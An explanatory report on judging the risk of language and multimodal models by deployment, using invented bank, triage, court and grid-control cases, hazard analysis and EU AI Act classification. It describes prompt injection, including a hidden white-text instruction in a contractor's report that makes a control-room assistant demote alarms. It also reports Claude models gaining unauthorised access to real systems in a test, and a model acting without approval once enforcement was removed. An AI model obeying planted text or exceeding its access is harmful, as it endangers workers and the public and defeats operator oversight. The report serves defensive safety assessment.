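# Assessing the risk of large language and multimodal models by where they are used: credit, health, law and infrastructure

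## Why the same model can be low risk in one use and high risk in another

Risk assessment by deployment means judging how much harm an AI model could do in one particular use, instead of giving the model a single safety grade. The distinction mattered less when most tools had one job. A traditional credit scorecard only scored credit, so judging the tool was much the same as judging its use. A bank can now use the same language model to tidy a memo and to draft a letter refusing someone a mortgage. A mistake in the letter does far more harm than a mistake in the memo, and the person harmed may never learn of it.

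### Models, systems and the organisations behind them

A foundation model is an AI model trained on broad data so that people can adapt it to many tasks. Most are large language models, which work mainly with text. A multimodal model is a foundation model that also takes in or produces images, scans, audio or video.

People usually use a model as part of an AI system, which also includes the software, data, tools and interface around the model. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference with GPT-5, a model, and ChatGPT, a system that combines several models with a chat interface, web access and links to other applications.

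Two kinds of organisation are responsible for a system. The provider develops it, or has it developed, and supplies it under its own name. The deployer uses it in its own work, as a bank, hospital, court or utility does. The European Union's AI Act defines both terms, and the European Commission's *Article 3* page gives the wording. A bank that commissions a lending assistant and puts it into service under the bank's own name is both provider and deployer. The provider also states the system's intended purpose in its instructions, marketing and technical documents, but actual use can drift from that purpose. For example, a hospital may buy a tool for writing discharge letters and find that nurses are asking it about doses.

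The deployment context is everything about the use that the model does not determine: who uses the system, on whom, for which decision, and with what authority, data, tools and human checks.

### What a test of the model leaves open

The AI Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of a harm and its severity. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), calls these two factors likelihood and impact. Testing a model on its own gives evidence about probability, because it measures how often the model gets things wrong, but almost none about severity, which depends on what happens after a wrong answer.

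Abbas, Hassani and Awad (2026), in *RADE*, show how risk depends on use with the example of one assistant that is asked to rewrite a meeting note, look up a supplier's current returns policy, and carry out an action on a customer's account. If the assistant gets the note wrong, the user fixes a sentence by hand. If it gets the account request wrong, it may take an action nobody authorised. An average accuracy score counts these two failures equally.

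Even evidence about how likely a model is to fail can be unreliable when the model moves from testing to use. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution (2026)* compared how language models handle questions of cause and effect in academic exercises and in requests for practical advice. The models remained cautious in 91.7 to 100% of the academic cases, but were much less cautious when a user wanted practical advice. A hospital that relied on the academic result might therefore overestimate how cautious a model would be with its patients. Bengio and colleagues describe a wider "evaluation gap", in which tests before deployment often seem to overstate how useful a system will be in practice because they leave out much of the complexity of real work.

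The rest of the system can also fail while the model performs as well as it did in testing. Abbas and colleagues give the example of a clinical assistant that runs entirely inside a hospital's network. Keeping the data on site helps privacy, but the assistant is still dangerous if the medical evidence it draws on is out of date. On security, Hashemi Natanzi and Tang (2026) argue in *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* that what a system can do outside the chat window often predicts its risk better than the size of its model. Their example is prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a document that the model will read. If the model is part of an assistant with access to private files and email, an injection that seldom works may still matter more than a trick that reliably makes an isolated chatbot misbehave.

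Model tests are still necessary. A model that cannot read a payslip will be a poor mortgage assistant at any bank, and finding this out costs less before a system is built around the model. Some dangers, such as help with making biological weapons, also arise in so many uses that developers test for them before release. But a good test score cannot establish that a use is safe before someone has specified that use.

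### Four cases

Four invented deployments serve as examples from here on. The table gives each in its starting form.

| Deployment | What the model reads | What it produces | Who acts on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mortgage assistant at a bank | Application forms, payslips and bank statements, many of them scans | A draft decision with reasons | A loan officer, who signs or changes the draft |
| Triage chatbot at a health service | A patient's typed account of symptoms | Advice on how urgently to seek care | The patient |
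| Case-file assistant at a court | Pleadings, witness statements and earlier rulings | A summary | The judge |
| Control-room assistant at an electricity utility | Alarms and camera images from substations | A ranked list of alarms with likely causes | The operator on shift |

Suppose a model that drafts mortgage decisions misreads a self-employed applicant's income and drafts a refusal. A loan officer who rechecks the tax return will probably see the mistake. A clerk who has no authority to overrule the draft will send the refusal. The harm to the applicant is equally severe in both uses, but much more likely in the second.

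Even when a loan officer reviews the model's work, the harm from a mistaken refusal depends on when it happens. An applicant who is still looking at houses can complain, wait two weeks and get the loan, but one who has already committed to buy may lose both the house and the deposit, and correcting the file afterwards recovers neither. The harm also depends on how many applicants the mistake affects. An officer who misunderstands self-employed income gets one pile of files wrong, while a model with the same fault can repeat it at every branch, and an applicant who turns to a second lender may be assessed by the same model there. If the bank lets the system send decisions without an officer's signature, nobody checks for a misread tax return before the letter goes out.

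When a triage chatbot advises patients directly, the person who acts on the output is also the person least able to check it. Having a nurse see the advice first, with the chance to ask the patient a question or two, lowers the risk without any change to the model. The chatbot's errors also differ in severity, since telling someone who is having a stroke to wait until Monday can do permanent damage, while sending a healthy person to an emergency department wastes an evening and some of a doctor's time.

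The number of errors grows with the number of conversations. If one conversation in 1,000 ends with dangerously relaxed advice, a clinic that handles 30 conversations a day produces about one such case a month, and a national service that handles 30,000 a day produces 30 a day. A health service might also let the chatbot close requests or cancel appointments by itself. A wrong answer would then remove the next chance for a clinician to notice the problem.

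When a model summarizes a case file, its worst mistake may be an omission. If the summary leaves out that a witness withdrew a statement, a judge who knows the file will notice, but a judge who reads only the summary has no reason to suspect that anything is missing.

Whether anyone can repair the damage depends on the kind of case. In a dispute over an unpaid invoice, an appeal can correct the error if somebody discovers the omission. A defendant wrongly denied bail, however, may spend the nights before the appeal in a cell. The risk also depends on how widely the assistant is used. If only one judge uses it, it affects only that judge's cases. If a justice ministry installs it in every court, a tendency to shorten the defence's arguments more than the prosecution's becomes a bias across the whole system, and appeal judges who read summaries from the same assistant may not correct it. If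 the assistant can also issue routine orders, it has taken over part of the judge's job, and a bad summary can lead to a court order before the judge has seen either.

The risk of using a model as an assistant in a grid control room depends first on whether it can only read from the grid's systems or can also send commands to them. If it can only read, a badly ranked alarm delays the operator by some minutes, and the operator has other instruments to consult. If it can also send commands, the same misjudgement can cut off a district or restore power to a line on which a crew is working. Engineers can often reconnect a district within hours, but they may need many months to replace a burnt-out transformer, and the death of a crew member is irreversible.

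If the assistant keeps its read access but its output goes to a contractor in the field, the contractor sees only the message and cannot check it against the instruments. The size of an outage matters partly because of who loses power. A fault on a rural line cuts power to a village, while a fault on the transmission network can cut it to hospitals, water pumps and people who depend on ventilators at home.

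### The factors that raise the stakes

The facts that changed in these cases fall under five factors: how severe the harm is for each person, whether anyone can reverse it, how many people it reaches, how far the system acts on its own, and how vulnerable those people are. Official lists include many of the same factors. IMDA's list covers AI agents, which use tools to act over several steps instead of only answering. The AI Act lists criteria for adding new uses to its legal category of high risk, which appear in *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up text of the Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke.

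The AI Act's list is stricter than IMDA's on reversibility. IMDA contrasts an agent that schedules meetings, which can be rescheduled, with one that sends email to outsiders. It also warns that a change becomes hard to reverse once it triggers an obligation such as a contract. Under the AI Act, an outcome that damages health, safety or fundamental rights never counts as easily reversible, even if technical means of correcting it exist. A bank therefore could not treat a discriminatory credit refusal as easily reversible just because its software can undo the decision.

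Under the Act, vulnerability depends on whether people can realistically opt out of the outcome, and whether their age, knowledge, money or status puts them in a weak position relative to the deployer. IMDA's list does not include vulnerability, although it distinguishes the four cases quite sharply. For example, a defendant cannot switch courts the way a mortgage applicant can usually switch lenders.

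Autonomy is the hardest of the five to classify. IMDA treats it as a factor in likelihood, because an agent that plans its own steps is less predictable than one that follows a set procedure. In *Generative AI in Systems Engineering*, Otten, Reis and colleagues (2026) rate it on a separate scale alongside impact, because it shows how far a human can still step in. They rate a tool that checks engineering requirements as low risk, because an engineer must approve every change it proposes. They rate a tool that decides whether a law applies to a situation as high risk, and call it fully automated, because its users lack the legal knowledge to check the answer.

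The legal tool counts as automated because nobody competent reviews its answer before somebody relies on it, even though the tool itself takes no action. By the same reasoning, the triage chatbot is fully automated in its starting form, and adding a button that says "I have read this advice" would not change that.

An organisation can apply these factors to the different tasks of a single agent. In an account published by IMDA, the software company Dayos describes scoring each type of request to its IT help desk by how severe a mistake would be, how easily it could be reversed and whether human review was realistic. Password resets are in a tier that covers 60% of requests, and the agent handles them without an engineer. When a connection between systems fails, the agent may only diagnose the fault and propose a repair, which an engineer must approve. Security changes are in the strictest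 tier.

### Risk before and after safeguards

Inherent risk is the risk before safeguards, and residual risk is what remains after them. Suppose the mortgage assistant drafts a wrongful refusal in 2 of every 100 files. That rate, together with the harm of a wrongful refusal, is the inherent risk. If loan officers catch three out of four of these drafts, one applicant in 200 still receives a wrongful refusal, and that is the residual risk. A safeguard can also reduce the severity of the harm. If a bank offers a quick second review before an applicant's purchase deadline, fewer people lose a house because of a wrongful refusal, even though the first decision is no more accurate.

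Assessors keep the two figures apart because safeguards weaken over time. People tend to accept a machine's output when they should question it, which is known as automation bias. If the loan officers grow used to good drafts and start to catch only one bad draft in four, wrongful refusals triple, to three in 200, even though the model's error rate has not changed. An assessor who recorded only the residual figure would not know how much of the bank's safety depended on the officers' attention.

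### The order of an assessment

An assessment has six steps. Assessors first describe the deployment, including who acts on the output and what could go wrong. They then assign it a risk level, such as low, medium or high, which determines how much checking it must undergo. They test the model on the task and observe the people who will use it. They use the results to estimate the probability and severity of each harm, with and without safeguards. The organisation then decides whether to go ahead, go ahead with limits, or stop. Assessors repeat the assessment when something in the description changes, such as the model version, the group of users, or whether a letter can be sent without a signature.

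## Describing a deployment and tracing how it could cause harm

An assessor begins with a written record of the deployment, because it is hard to see how a system could cause harm without knowing what it can reach and who relies on it. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang offer a compact form for the record. They describe a deployment scenario S as six parts:

S = (M, C, D, T, A, H)

M is the model or group of models. C is the context pipeline, the software that assembles the model's input for each request, including its standing instructions. D is the data the system can reach, and T is its tools and outside connections. A is the authority the organisation has delegated to the system. H is human oversight, including what staff do after an incident.

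Hashemi Natanzi and Tang write about security, and their six parts do not include the people a mistake would hurt. An assessor concerned with more than security has to add these people, who at the electricity utility are the field crews and everyone who depends on the network.

### The record for the control-room assistant

The table fills in the six parts for the utility's control-room assistant, which ranks alarms for the operator on shift.

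| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Model | One multimodal model, with its exact version |
| Context pipeline | New alarms, the latest camera image from each substation concerned, passages from maintenance reports, and an instruction to rank by urgency |
| Data | Alarm log, camera images, equipment manuals, maintenance reports |
| Tools | Search of the log and the documents, with no connection to the switching system |
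| Delegated authority | Orders the alarms on the main screen and suggests causes |
| Human oversight | One operator, with the unranked alarm log on a second screen, and an engineer on call who can turn the assistant off |

The initial description of the assistant mentioned only alarms and camera images. The record adds maintenance reports, which the assistant searches for likely causes. Outside contractors write some of those reports, so people outside the utility can write text that the model reads. One of the eight review questions that Hashemi Natanzi and Tang recommend is about such untrusted content. Another is whether the organisation could later reconstruct which model version and which documents led to a given output. For the utility, that means keeping each ranked list with the images and passages used to produce it.

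The entry for delegated authority is easy to understate. Otten and colleagues use four levels of autonomy. At level 0 the model only improves what a person has written, at level 1 a person approves each suggestion, at level 2 the system does the task while a person watches, and at level 3 nobody oversees the result. The assistant is at level 2 when it produces the ranking, because nobody approves the ranking before it appears on the screen, and it determines what the operator looks at first. Rating the whole assistant at level 1 because the operator decides on every switching command would miss this. The risk assessment template in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) avoids the problem by including an autonomy level for each class of task.

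A model's capabilities should not determine what it is permitted to do. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) gives the example of an agent that can find and repair gaps in a company's data on its own. The company still requires a supervisor to approve consequential repairs, because a bad one could corrupt data downstream. If the utility's provider delivers a more capable model next year, the first row of the record changes, but the fifth should stay the same until somebody decides to change it.

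### Authority on paper and in practice

The *Data Governance* template requires evidence for each answer, and a new assessment whenever the system's authority changes. Evidence matters most for the rows on tools and authority, because an answer such as "No connection to the switching system" may describe the design but not what was installed. To check, an engineer can log in with the assistant's credentials, try to send a command to a test breaker, and file the result with the record.

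In September 2026 the AI company Anthropic reported on four cybersecurity tests of its Claude models. The instructions described the test environment as a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left the models connected, and they gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems.

Software can enforce some of the limits that a record describes, for example by restricting the assistant to reading data. *Large Language Model Assisted Operational Monitoring* (2026) presents an assistant for local networks with battery storage. The assistant turns an operator's question into a read-only database query, then compares the result with voltage and power limits.

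Mylonas, Foti and Varvarigos (2026), in *A Governance-Aware Large Language Model Orchestrated Agentic Digital Twin*, go further with an assistant for transmission control rooms. The assistant works on a digital twin, a computer model of the Greek grid that takes in operating measurements. The language model can only choose analysis tools from an approved list and fill in their settings. A layer of ordinary software, which the model cannot bypass, checks every request. It rejects tools that are not on the list, stops runs that take too many steps, and holds any action that would have effects outside the analysis until the operator approves that exact action. It also fills in every number in the answer from the calculated results, so the model cannot invent one.

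Mylonas and colleagues tested four language models in 1,416 runs, some of them with hostile requests, manipulated data or failed services. No run broke the rules. When they removed the software layer that enforces the rules, the same model went ahead without approval in all 45 runs that required it. This is strong evidence that an approval rule needs software to enforce it, but weaker evidence that the model's advice is good. In a separate set of 590 runs, the main model completed 93.7% of its tasks, so about one in 16 failed even though no rule was broken. These were also benchmark runs, so they don't measure how carefully an operator would read an approval request during a storm.

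### Looking for hazards part by part

After describing the deployment, the assessor looks for hazards, which are conditions or events that can lead to harm. In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), the assessor examines each part of the system in turn to determine how it could fail, how the failure would affect the other parts, and how someone would notice it.

At the utility, a camera lens can fog up, and the model may describe the grey image anyway. The alarm feed can drop messages. The document search can return the manual for an older type of transformer, and the model can suggest a cause that nothing in the data supports. It helps to ask how anyone would notice each failure, because some are harder to detect than others. Simple software can detect a grey image, but a list with one alarm missing looks like a complete list. The utility therefore needs an independent count of the alarms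 that substations send.

FMEA suits failures that start in one part, but according to *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026), most accidents in complex systems that rely on software come from unsafe interactions between parts and from inadequate control. Suppose the assistant ranks alarms correctly by urgency, the main screen shows the top ten as designed, and the operator works from the top as trained. On a stormy night, an alarm about a slowly worsening transformer could stay in eleventh place, off the main screen, for two hours. No part has failed, so an assessor who checks the parts one by one may miss this hazard.

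### Working back from losses with STPA

System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) starts from the outcomes people want to avoid and works back to their causes. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) describes STPA's four steps, which assessors carry out in order.

The first step lists losses and hazards. For the utility, the losses are death or injury, a long power cut, and damage to equipment that takes months to replace. STPA uses "hazard" in a narrower sense than FMEA does. It means a state of the system that will lead to a loss if outside conditions are at their worst. A missed alarm is therefore a possible cause of a hazard. The hazards themselves are states such as these:

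- a line is live while a crew is working on it
- a transformer stays in service while it overheats
- a line carries more current than it can bear

Turning each hazard around gives a constraint, for example that no line may be live while a crew is working on it.

The second step maps who controls what. The operator controls the grid by disconnecting and reconnecting equipment, and receives measurements, alarms and images in return. The assistant is now part of this feedback. It shapes what the operator believes about the grid, though it sends no commands. Managers oversee the operator and control staffing, procedures and the assistant's settings.

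In the third step, the assessor checks whether each control action could be unsafe in any of four ways. The table shows this check for the operator's switching commands.

| How the action is unsafe | Example at the utility | Possible cause in the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| The operator does not take it | An overheating transformer stays connected | A missed alarm |
| The operator takes it when it creates a hazard | The operator reconnects a line while a crew is working on it | A misread image |
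| The timing or order is wrong | The operator reduces the load on a line after it has sagged into a tree | Advice that comes too late |
| It lasts too long or ends too soon | A transformer runs overloaded for longer than its short-term limit allows | An alarm that leaves the list once the operator acknowledges it |

The fourth step is to explain how each unsafe action could happen. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) describes every controller as having a process model, which is its picture of the current situation, and a control algorithm, which is how it chooses what to do. An operator whose picture is wrong can follow every procedure and still give a dangerous command.

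The missed alarm could start with a faulty sensor that repeats the same message dozens of times a minute. The assistant groups alarms by substation to keep the list short, and it puts the transformer's one temperature alarm into a group labelled "sensor fault". The operator sees the label and doesn't check the alarms in the group.

For the misread image, suppose that crews earth a line before they touch it, using a switch in view of the substation camera. In low evening sun, the model reads the closed switch as open and reports that the work seems to be finished. The utility's permit system should still stop the operator from reconnecting the line. But STPA assumes the worst conditions, so the assessor also has to consider an evening when the crew is running late and the office has already closed the permit.

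A test on a quiet afternoon, when a new list takes five seconds, may not reveal the problem of late advice. In a storm, hundreds of alarms wait in the queue, and the list on the screen may be four minutes old with no indication of its age. *Fine-Tuning LLMs to Generate Economical and Reliable Actions for the Power Grid* (2026) describes operators balancing reliability, cost and rules under tight time limits, so the assistant is likely to be slowest when they have the least time.

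The hidden instruction comes in through the maintenance reports, where a contractor's file contains a line of white text on a white page that tells any AI system to treat alarms from one substation as tests. The assistant finds the file while looking for causes and moves that substation's alarms to the bottom of the list. As with the missed alarm, a transformer stays connected when it should not. The remedy is different because better grouping of alarms would not stop the assistant from following the instruction.

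A correct command from the operator can also fail to produce the right result. For example, one of the three poles of a breaker on a three-phase line may stick. If the assistant reports from the camera image that the breaker is open, the operator has no reason to check. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) adds that an unsafe action can occur even when every component in the loop works properly, as with the alarm in eleventh place.

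### From causes to design changes

*Hazard Analysis*, a guide from the engineers' association IEEE, ranks design changes that remove a hazard above safeguards, and safeguards above warnings or procedures. The utility could stop using images to determine switch positions and rely on sensors in the switches. If that is too expensive, the software could require a second source before it shows a line as ready to reconnect. A note saying "read from a camera image" is the weakest choice, because it leaves all the checking to the operator.

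To guard against the hidden instruction, ordinary software could rank the most serious classes of alarm before the model reads any document. A contractor's text could then still distort the suggested cause, but not the position of those alarms in the list. To guard against late advice, the software could replace the ranked list with the plain alarm log once the list reaches a certain age.

The evidence that STPA finds more than other methods comes mainly from practice. Mylius cites a pilot at Google, where two engineers working part-time for five months found defects in a service. The analysis would probably have prevented at least four major incidents if they had done it at the start. That is encouraging, but a company's review of its own incidents is not a controlled comparison. STPA also depends on the map from the second step. An assessor who leaves the contractors off the map will not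 find the hidden instruction. The method does not estimate how probable each cause is, so assessors have to work that out separately.

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) is still useful for parts such as cameras and data feeds, whose failures are well known and quick to analyze. For a system that mostly influences people, system-theoretic process analysis (STPA) should come first.

### Hazards that come with images

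A camera or scanner gives the model another way to be wrong, most obviously when the image quality is poor. *DialBench* (2025) notes that many older meters with needles are still used in electricity grids, and describes earlier work on reading them despite motion blur. An assistant that reads such meters through a camera also has to cope with glare, rain on the lens and bad angles.

Models can misread gauges even when the images are good, though. Fu, Santos-Martín and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Motion*, filmed three kinds of gauge under steady lighting, to minimize blur, while a machine moved the indicator at known speeds. They gave the 54 videos to two GPT-5 models and two Gemini 3 models. To pass, a model's average error had to stay within 5% and its readings had to follow the true movement closely. Only GPT-5.4 Thinking passed, and only in two settings of one gauge. Some models reported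 the same value while the needle kept moving, or held a value for several frames and then jumped.

In a control room, a model that loses track of a gauge could report a steady temperature while a transformer heats up. The models tested date from late 2025 and early 2026, and newer ones may do better, so a utility should repeat the test with its own model and gauges. The test should use moving needles, because some of the models that lost track of a gauge had read its starting position correctly.

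Models also tend to report what is usual, even when a picture shows something else. *Can Vision–Language Models Truly Understand Images?* (2026) tested them on pictures that go against common expectations. The best commercial model answered about 60% of the questions correctly, and people answered 96%. The researchers chose misleading pictures, so error rates on ordinary photographs should be much lower. But the photograph that matters most to an operator is often unusual, such as one of a breaker with two poles open and the third closed.

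Text in an image can lead a model to discount the rest of the scene. In *SIGNPOST-Bench*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked 20 models where street scenes and other photographs were taken. They then edited the signs to suggest a different location and left the buildings, roads and landscape unchanged. The median error rose from 282 to 1,347 kilometres. Depending on the model, between 6.5% and 20.1% of the guesses were within 50 kilometres of the false location. A model's accuracy on the unedited pictures did not fully predict how well it resisted the false signs.

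Signs are usually good evidence of a location, and the models did better with the original signs than with none, so some reliance on them is reasonable. The models also had to answer without first writing out their reasoning. Still, a substation has plenty of text that can mislead. If a crew replaces a transformer and leaves the old number plate on the fence, the assistant may describe the fault correctly but assign it to the wrong unit. Text in an image can also carry an instruction, just as text in a report can. The mortgage assistant has this problem too, because applicants supply the scans it reads.

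The last of these hazards is conflict between an image and its accompanying text. *Mechanisms of Prompt-Induced Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reviews earlier research which found that models tend to favour the text. The paper's own experiments gave models a question that misstated the number of objects in a picture. As the true number grew, the models stopped correcting the error and accepted it.

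An operator who asks why breaker 4 has tripped may therefore get a plausible explanation even though the camera shows the breaker closed. The same could happen if the pipeline sends a false alarm message with an image that contradicts it. One possible safeguard is to have the model describe the image before it receives the alarm text, and to show the operator any disagreement between the two. The record should list what text accompanies each image, because a test with images alone would miss this hazard.

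### Risk cards from a description of the use

Hazard analysis takes days of skilled work, and several groups have tried to automate part of it. *LITMUS* (Tirupathi, Daly and colleagues, IBM Research, November 2026) turns a short description of a use case into a risk card, a structured summary of the risks that apply to that use case.

The software combines the description with one of the 24 risk types in a catalogue from MIT to form a claim such as "unfair discrimination is a risk in a speech-command system for cars". A language model splits the claim into smaller ones about parts of the use. The software searches the web for passages relevant to each smaller claim, and a statistical model uses them to estimate how likely that claim is to be true. If the evidence supports more than half of the smaller claims, the risk counts as relevant. The results form a dataset of claims with evidence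 for and against them, and the card lists the relevant risks with their sources.

Tirupathi and colleagues tested LITMUS on 320 pairs of a use and a risk. They based 200 pairs on real events in the AI Incident Database, rewritten to describe the AI system before anything went wrong. ChatGPT wrote the other 120 as examples in which the risk does not apply. LITMUS scored an F1 of 0.91 out of 1. F1 combines the share of flagged risks that apply with the share of applicable risks that are flagged.

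That result is less impressive than it looks, because a program that flagged every risk for every use would score 0.77 on the same pairs, and an ordinary language model, GPT-OSS-120B, scored 0.92. LITMUS also wrongly flagged 33 of the 120 pairs in which the risk did not apply to the use, although ChatGPT had written those pairs to be unrelated. Risks that nearly apply would probably be harder to rule out.

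LITMUS had a clearer advantage when the researchers reversed the claim to say that something was *not* a risk. Its F1 stayed at 0.91, while the plain model's fell to 0.87 because it wrongly flagged a risk in 55 of the 120 pairs. LITMUS's sources were also easier to check because they came from a search. Of 75 references that the plain model supplied, fewer than one in five had the correct author, year, publication and link.

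The score does not show that LITMUS would find a new hazard. LITMUS treats a risk as unsupported whether its search finds no evidence about the risk or finds evidence against it. In one error, it found research on accurate house-price forecasting models and concluded that poor performance was not a supported risk. In the real incident, the property company Zillow had closed its home-buying division after inaccurate predictions.

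A card also omits how likely or severe a harm is and who would suffer it. For the control-room assistant, a card might correctly list security attacks as relevant, but a map of the deployment would be needed to show that a contractor's report can push an alarm down the list. Tirupathi and colleagues mention another format, the Impact Assessment Card of 2025, which presents risks and benefits visually for different audiences but still depends on someone having analyzed them.

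### Hazards found by experts and by language models

An assessor could also ask a language model to do the whole hazard analysis. The research institute Fraunhofer IKS, in *From "ChatGPT, list hazards" to reliable hazard identification*, warns that a single request for a list often gives results that are inconsistently structured and hard to trace. Giving the model a method to follow may help. Qi, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Safety Analysis in the Era of Large Language Models*, used ChatGPT for STPA on a car's emergency brake and on a system that manages electricity demand. ChatGPT was not reliable enough on its own, but it could outperform human experts when the work was carefully divided.

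That result is now out of date, and so are most of the others. *The Competence Shadow* (Siddique, 2026) collects several. In one study, 64% of a model's answers contained useful information. In another, experts had to correct about half of the unsafe control actions that ChatGPT-4 wrote. When four models analysed industrial processes, between 19% and 37% of their scenarios were valid. Today's models may well do better, but it is hard to say by how much, because there is no complete list of hazards to check them against. Siddique notes that five experienced engineers will draw five different diagrams of how the same system could fail.

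Siddique is mainly concerned that engineers who start from a model's list tend to think in its categories and spend most of their time checking its entries. They may also doubt a hazard that they found and the model did not, and their managers may cut the time for analysis because the first draft took minutes. These problems would remain even with a much better model. Siddique's estimate that checking takes up 60 to 70% of the effort is an assumption in a theoretical model, but research on automation bias makes the general pattern plausible. Siddique cites a field experiment with 758 consultants in which AI help lowered performance by 19 percentage points on tasks beyond the AI's abilities.

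An analysis tool can have hazards of its own. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* applies STPA to a language model that carries out STPA, and finds problems such as unlogged requests, results credited to the wrong model version, and a system description altered to steer the analysis. An assessor who uses such a tool should therefore keep its inputs and version with the deployment record.

Siddique's theory favours having people and the model work separately and then merge their results, or having people finish their own analysis before asking the model what they missed. At the utility, operators and field crews would write down the switching mistakes they fear most before seeing the model's list.

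## How the EU's list of high-risk uses applies to general-purpose models

After assessors describe a deployment and trace its hazards, they give it a risk level. In the European Union they cannot choose the level freely, because the AI Act defines a legal class of high-risk systems. The European Commission's *AI Act* page describes four levels. The Act bans nine practices, such as social scoring. High-risk systems are legal but subject to duties such as risk management and human oversight. Systems at the next level must meet transparency rules, and those with minimal risk are almost unregulated.

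The EU's AI Act assigns risk classes to systems, not to the models inside them. The European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, last updated October 2026) explains that the Act regulates general-purpose models separately, according to their capabilities. A language model therefore has no class of its own under Article 6, which sets the rules for classifying systems as high-risk.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) interpret Article 6 using many worked examples. The Commission published them on 19 May, more than three months after the deadline given in Bollard, King and colleagues' *High Risk AI System Guidance Published* (2026). According to *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026*, a guide by the compliance vendor Secure Privacy, the Commission took comments until 23 July and promised a final version by the end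 of the year. It does not appear to have adopted one by early December. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. National authorities will probably still follow them, according to Addleshaw Goddard's *EU AI Act draft Commission guidelines classification high-risk AI systems*.

### The two routes into the high-risk class

Annex I of the Act lists EU product-safety laws for toys, lifts, medical devices, cars and many other goods. Under Article 6(1), an AI system is high-risk if it is one of these products, or a safety component of one, and the product law requires an outside body to assess the product before it goes on sale. Some product laws let a manufacturer skip the outside assessment by following official standards, but the European Commission still treats the system as high-risk.

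A component can count as a safety component because its purpose is safety, as with a camera system that stops a robot when a person comes near. It can also count because its failure would be dangerous, whatever its purpose. The Commission's example of this second kind is AI that adjusts combustion in a household gas appliance to save energy, which is a safety component if a fault could produce carbon monoxide. AI that only schedules the heating is not a safety component, because a fault would mean a cold house or a higher bill.

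The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law of 8 July that amended the Act, changed this definition because legislators thought the old wording could cover too much. Its preamble limits safety functions to those the provider intends, and excludes functions that only assist users, improve performance or add convenience. The draft guidelines quote the old definition but already give "safety function" much the same meaning. Their machinery examples are more out of date because, as *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* explains, the amendment moved machinery into the part of Annex I that is regulated mainly by sector law.

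Under Article 6(2), a system is high-risk if its intended purpose is one of the uses listed in Annex III. The annex has eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democracy. Only specific uses within each area count. For example, a bank's AI is high-risk if it evaluates whether a person is creditworthy, but not just because it belongs to a bank. The list is closed, and the Commission can change it only through a formal procedure.

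### The order of the questions

The draft guidelines work as a series of questions:

1. What does the provider intend the system to be used for?
2. Is the system a regulated product, or a safety component of one, that needs outside assessment? If so, it is high-risk and cannot be exempted.
3. Does its intended purpose include a use in Annex III? If not, it is not high-risk by that route.
4. Does it profile people? If it does and the use is listed, it is high-risk.
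5. Does it meet one of four conditions for exemption? If not, it is high-risk.

The intended purpose of a product with one job is usually obvious. A general assistant can attempt almost anything a customer asks, so the European Commission looks at all of the provider's material together, including instructions, contracts, usage policies, advertising and technical documents. If the material presents the assistant as useful for practically everything and does not consistently exclude the uses in Annex III, those uses are part of the assistant's intended purpose.

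Paragraph 12 of the draft adds that a bare exclusion in the terms of service is not enough to keep a system out of the high-risk category. Limits have to be concrete and consistent across all the provider's material. If the terms forbid credit decisions but the provider's website shows a bank manager using the assistant to compare loan applicants, the system would still be high-risk, because the provider is promoting the use it claims to exclude.

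Technical limits can also help keep a general-purpose model off the high-risk list. In its discussion of elections, the European Commission describes a general chatbot that tells users it cannot give voting advice, and places it outside the entry on influencing votes. The same reasoning could presumably apply to an assistant that declines to rate loan applicants.

Read literally, paragraph 12 would make many office assistants high-risk, since their providers sell them as help with any kind of work. More likely, providers will write better exclusions. Under the Act, a system's intended use can make it high-risk, but foreseeable misuse cannot. If a provider foresees that its assistant could be used for credit decisions, that use is misuse if the provider clearly rules it out, but may count as an intended use if the provider doesn't mention it.

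### Human review and linked components

Otten and colleagues' autonomy scale gives a system a lower rating if a person approves every suggestion, but under Annex III, a loan officer's signature does not by itself take a system out of the high-risk class. The European Commission reasons that human review does not change a system's purpose. The Act also requires human oversight of every high-risk system, so a provider cannot cite that oversight as a reason its system is not high-risk.

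For most listed uses, the EU sets the risk class by inherent risk, meaning the risk before safeguards such as human review are considered. This is prudent because finding out whether human review works requires separate tests.

A person's role can still help to show that the system's task is minor enough for an exemption. The draft describes a system that transcribes and summarises an official's interview with someone applying for public benefits. The system is exempt because the official was at the interview and can check the summary from memory. The case for exemption would be much weaker if the summary went to an official who had not been there.

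Providers also cannot avoid the high-risk classification by splitting a system into small parts. If several AI components together materially influence a decision about a person, the Commission treats them as one system. Influence is material when it affects the substance of the decision, and therefore its outcome. The rule also covers agents, where one step may sort the documents, another look up the rules and a third write the answer.

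The draft illustrates this with a system for handling repetitive claims in court. One module extracts the facts and groups similar cases, another finds earlier decisions, and a third suggests text for the ruling. The first module could be exempt on its own, but it is high-risk as part of this system.

The same reasoning applies to the component that reads scanned documents for the mortgage assistant. If it turns a payslip into a table that feeds a draft decision, it is part of the high-risk system, even though the task looks clerical, because a misread income can lead to a wrongful refusal. A component can be exempt only if it is separable and its output does not materially influence the individual case.

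### The four exemptions

Article 6(3) lets a provider exempt a system from Annex III if the system meets any one of four conditions. The examples in the table come from the draft or follow its reasoning.

| Condition | Example that qualifies | Example that goes too far |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow procedural task | Sorting school applications by the grade applied for | Labelling documents as more or less useful |
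| Improving finished human work | Polishing the style of a judgment that a judge has written | Proposing a substantially different decision |
| Detecting patterns in past decisions | Flagging inconsistencies in a teacher's grading | Proposing a new grade |
| Preparing for an assessment | Showing an official the rules on a benefit | Recommending whether to grant it |

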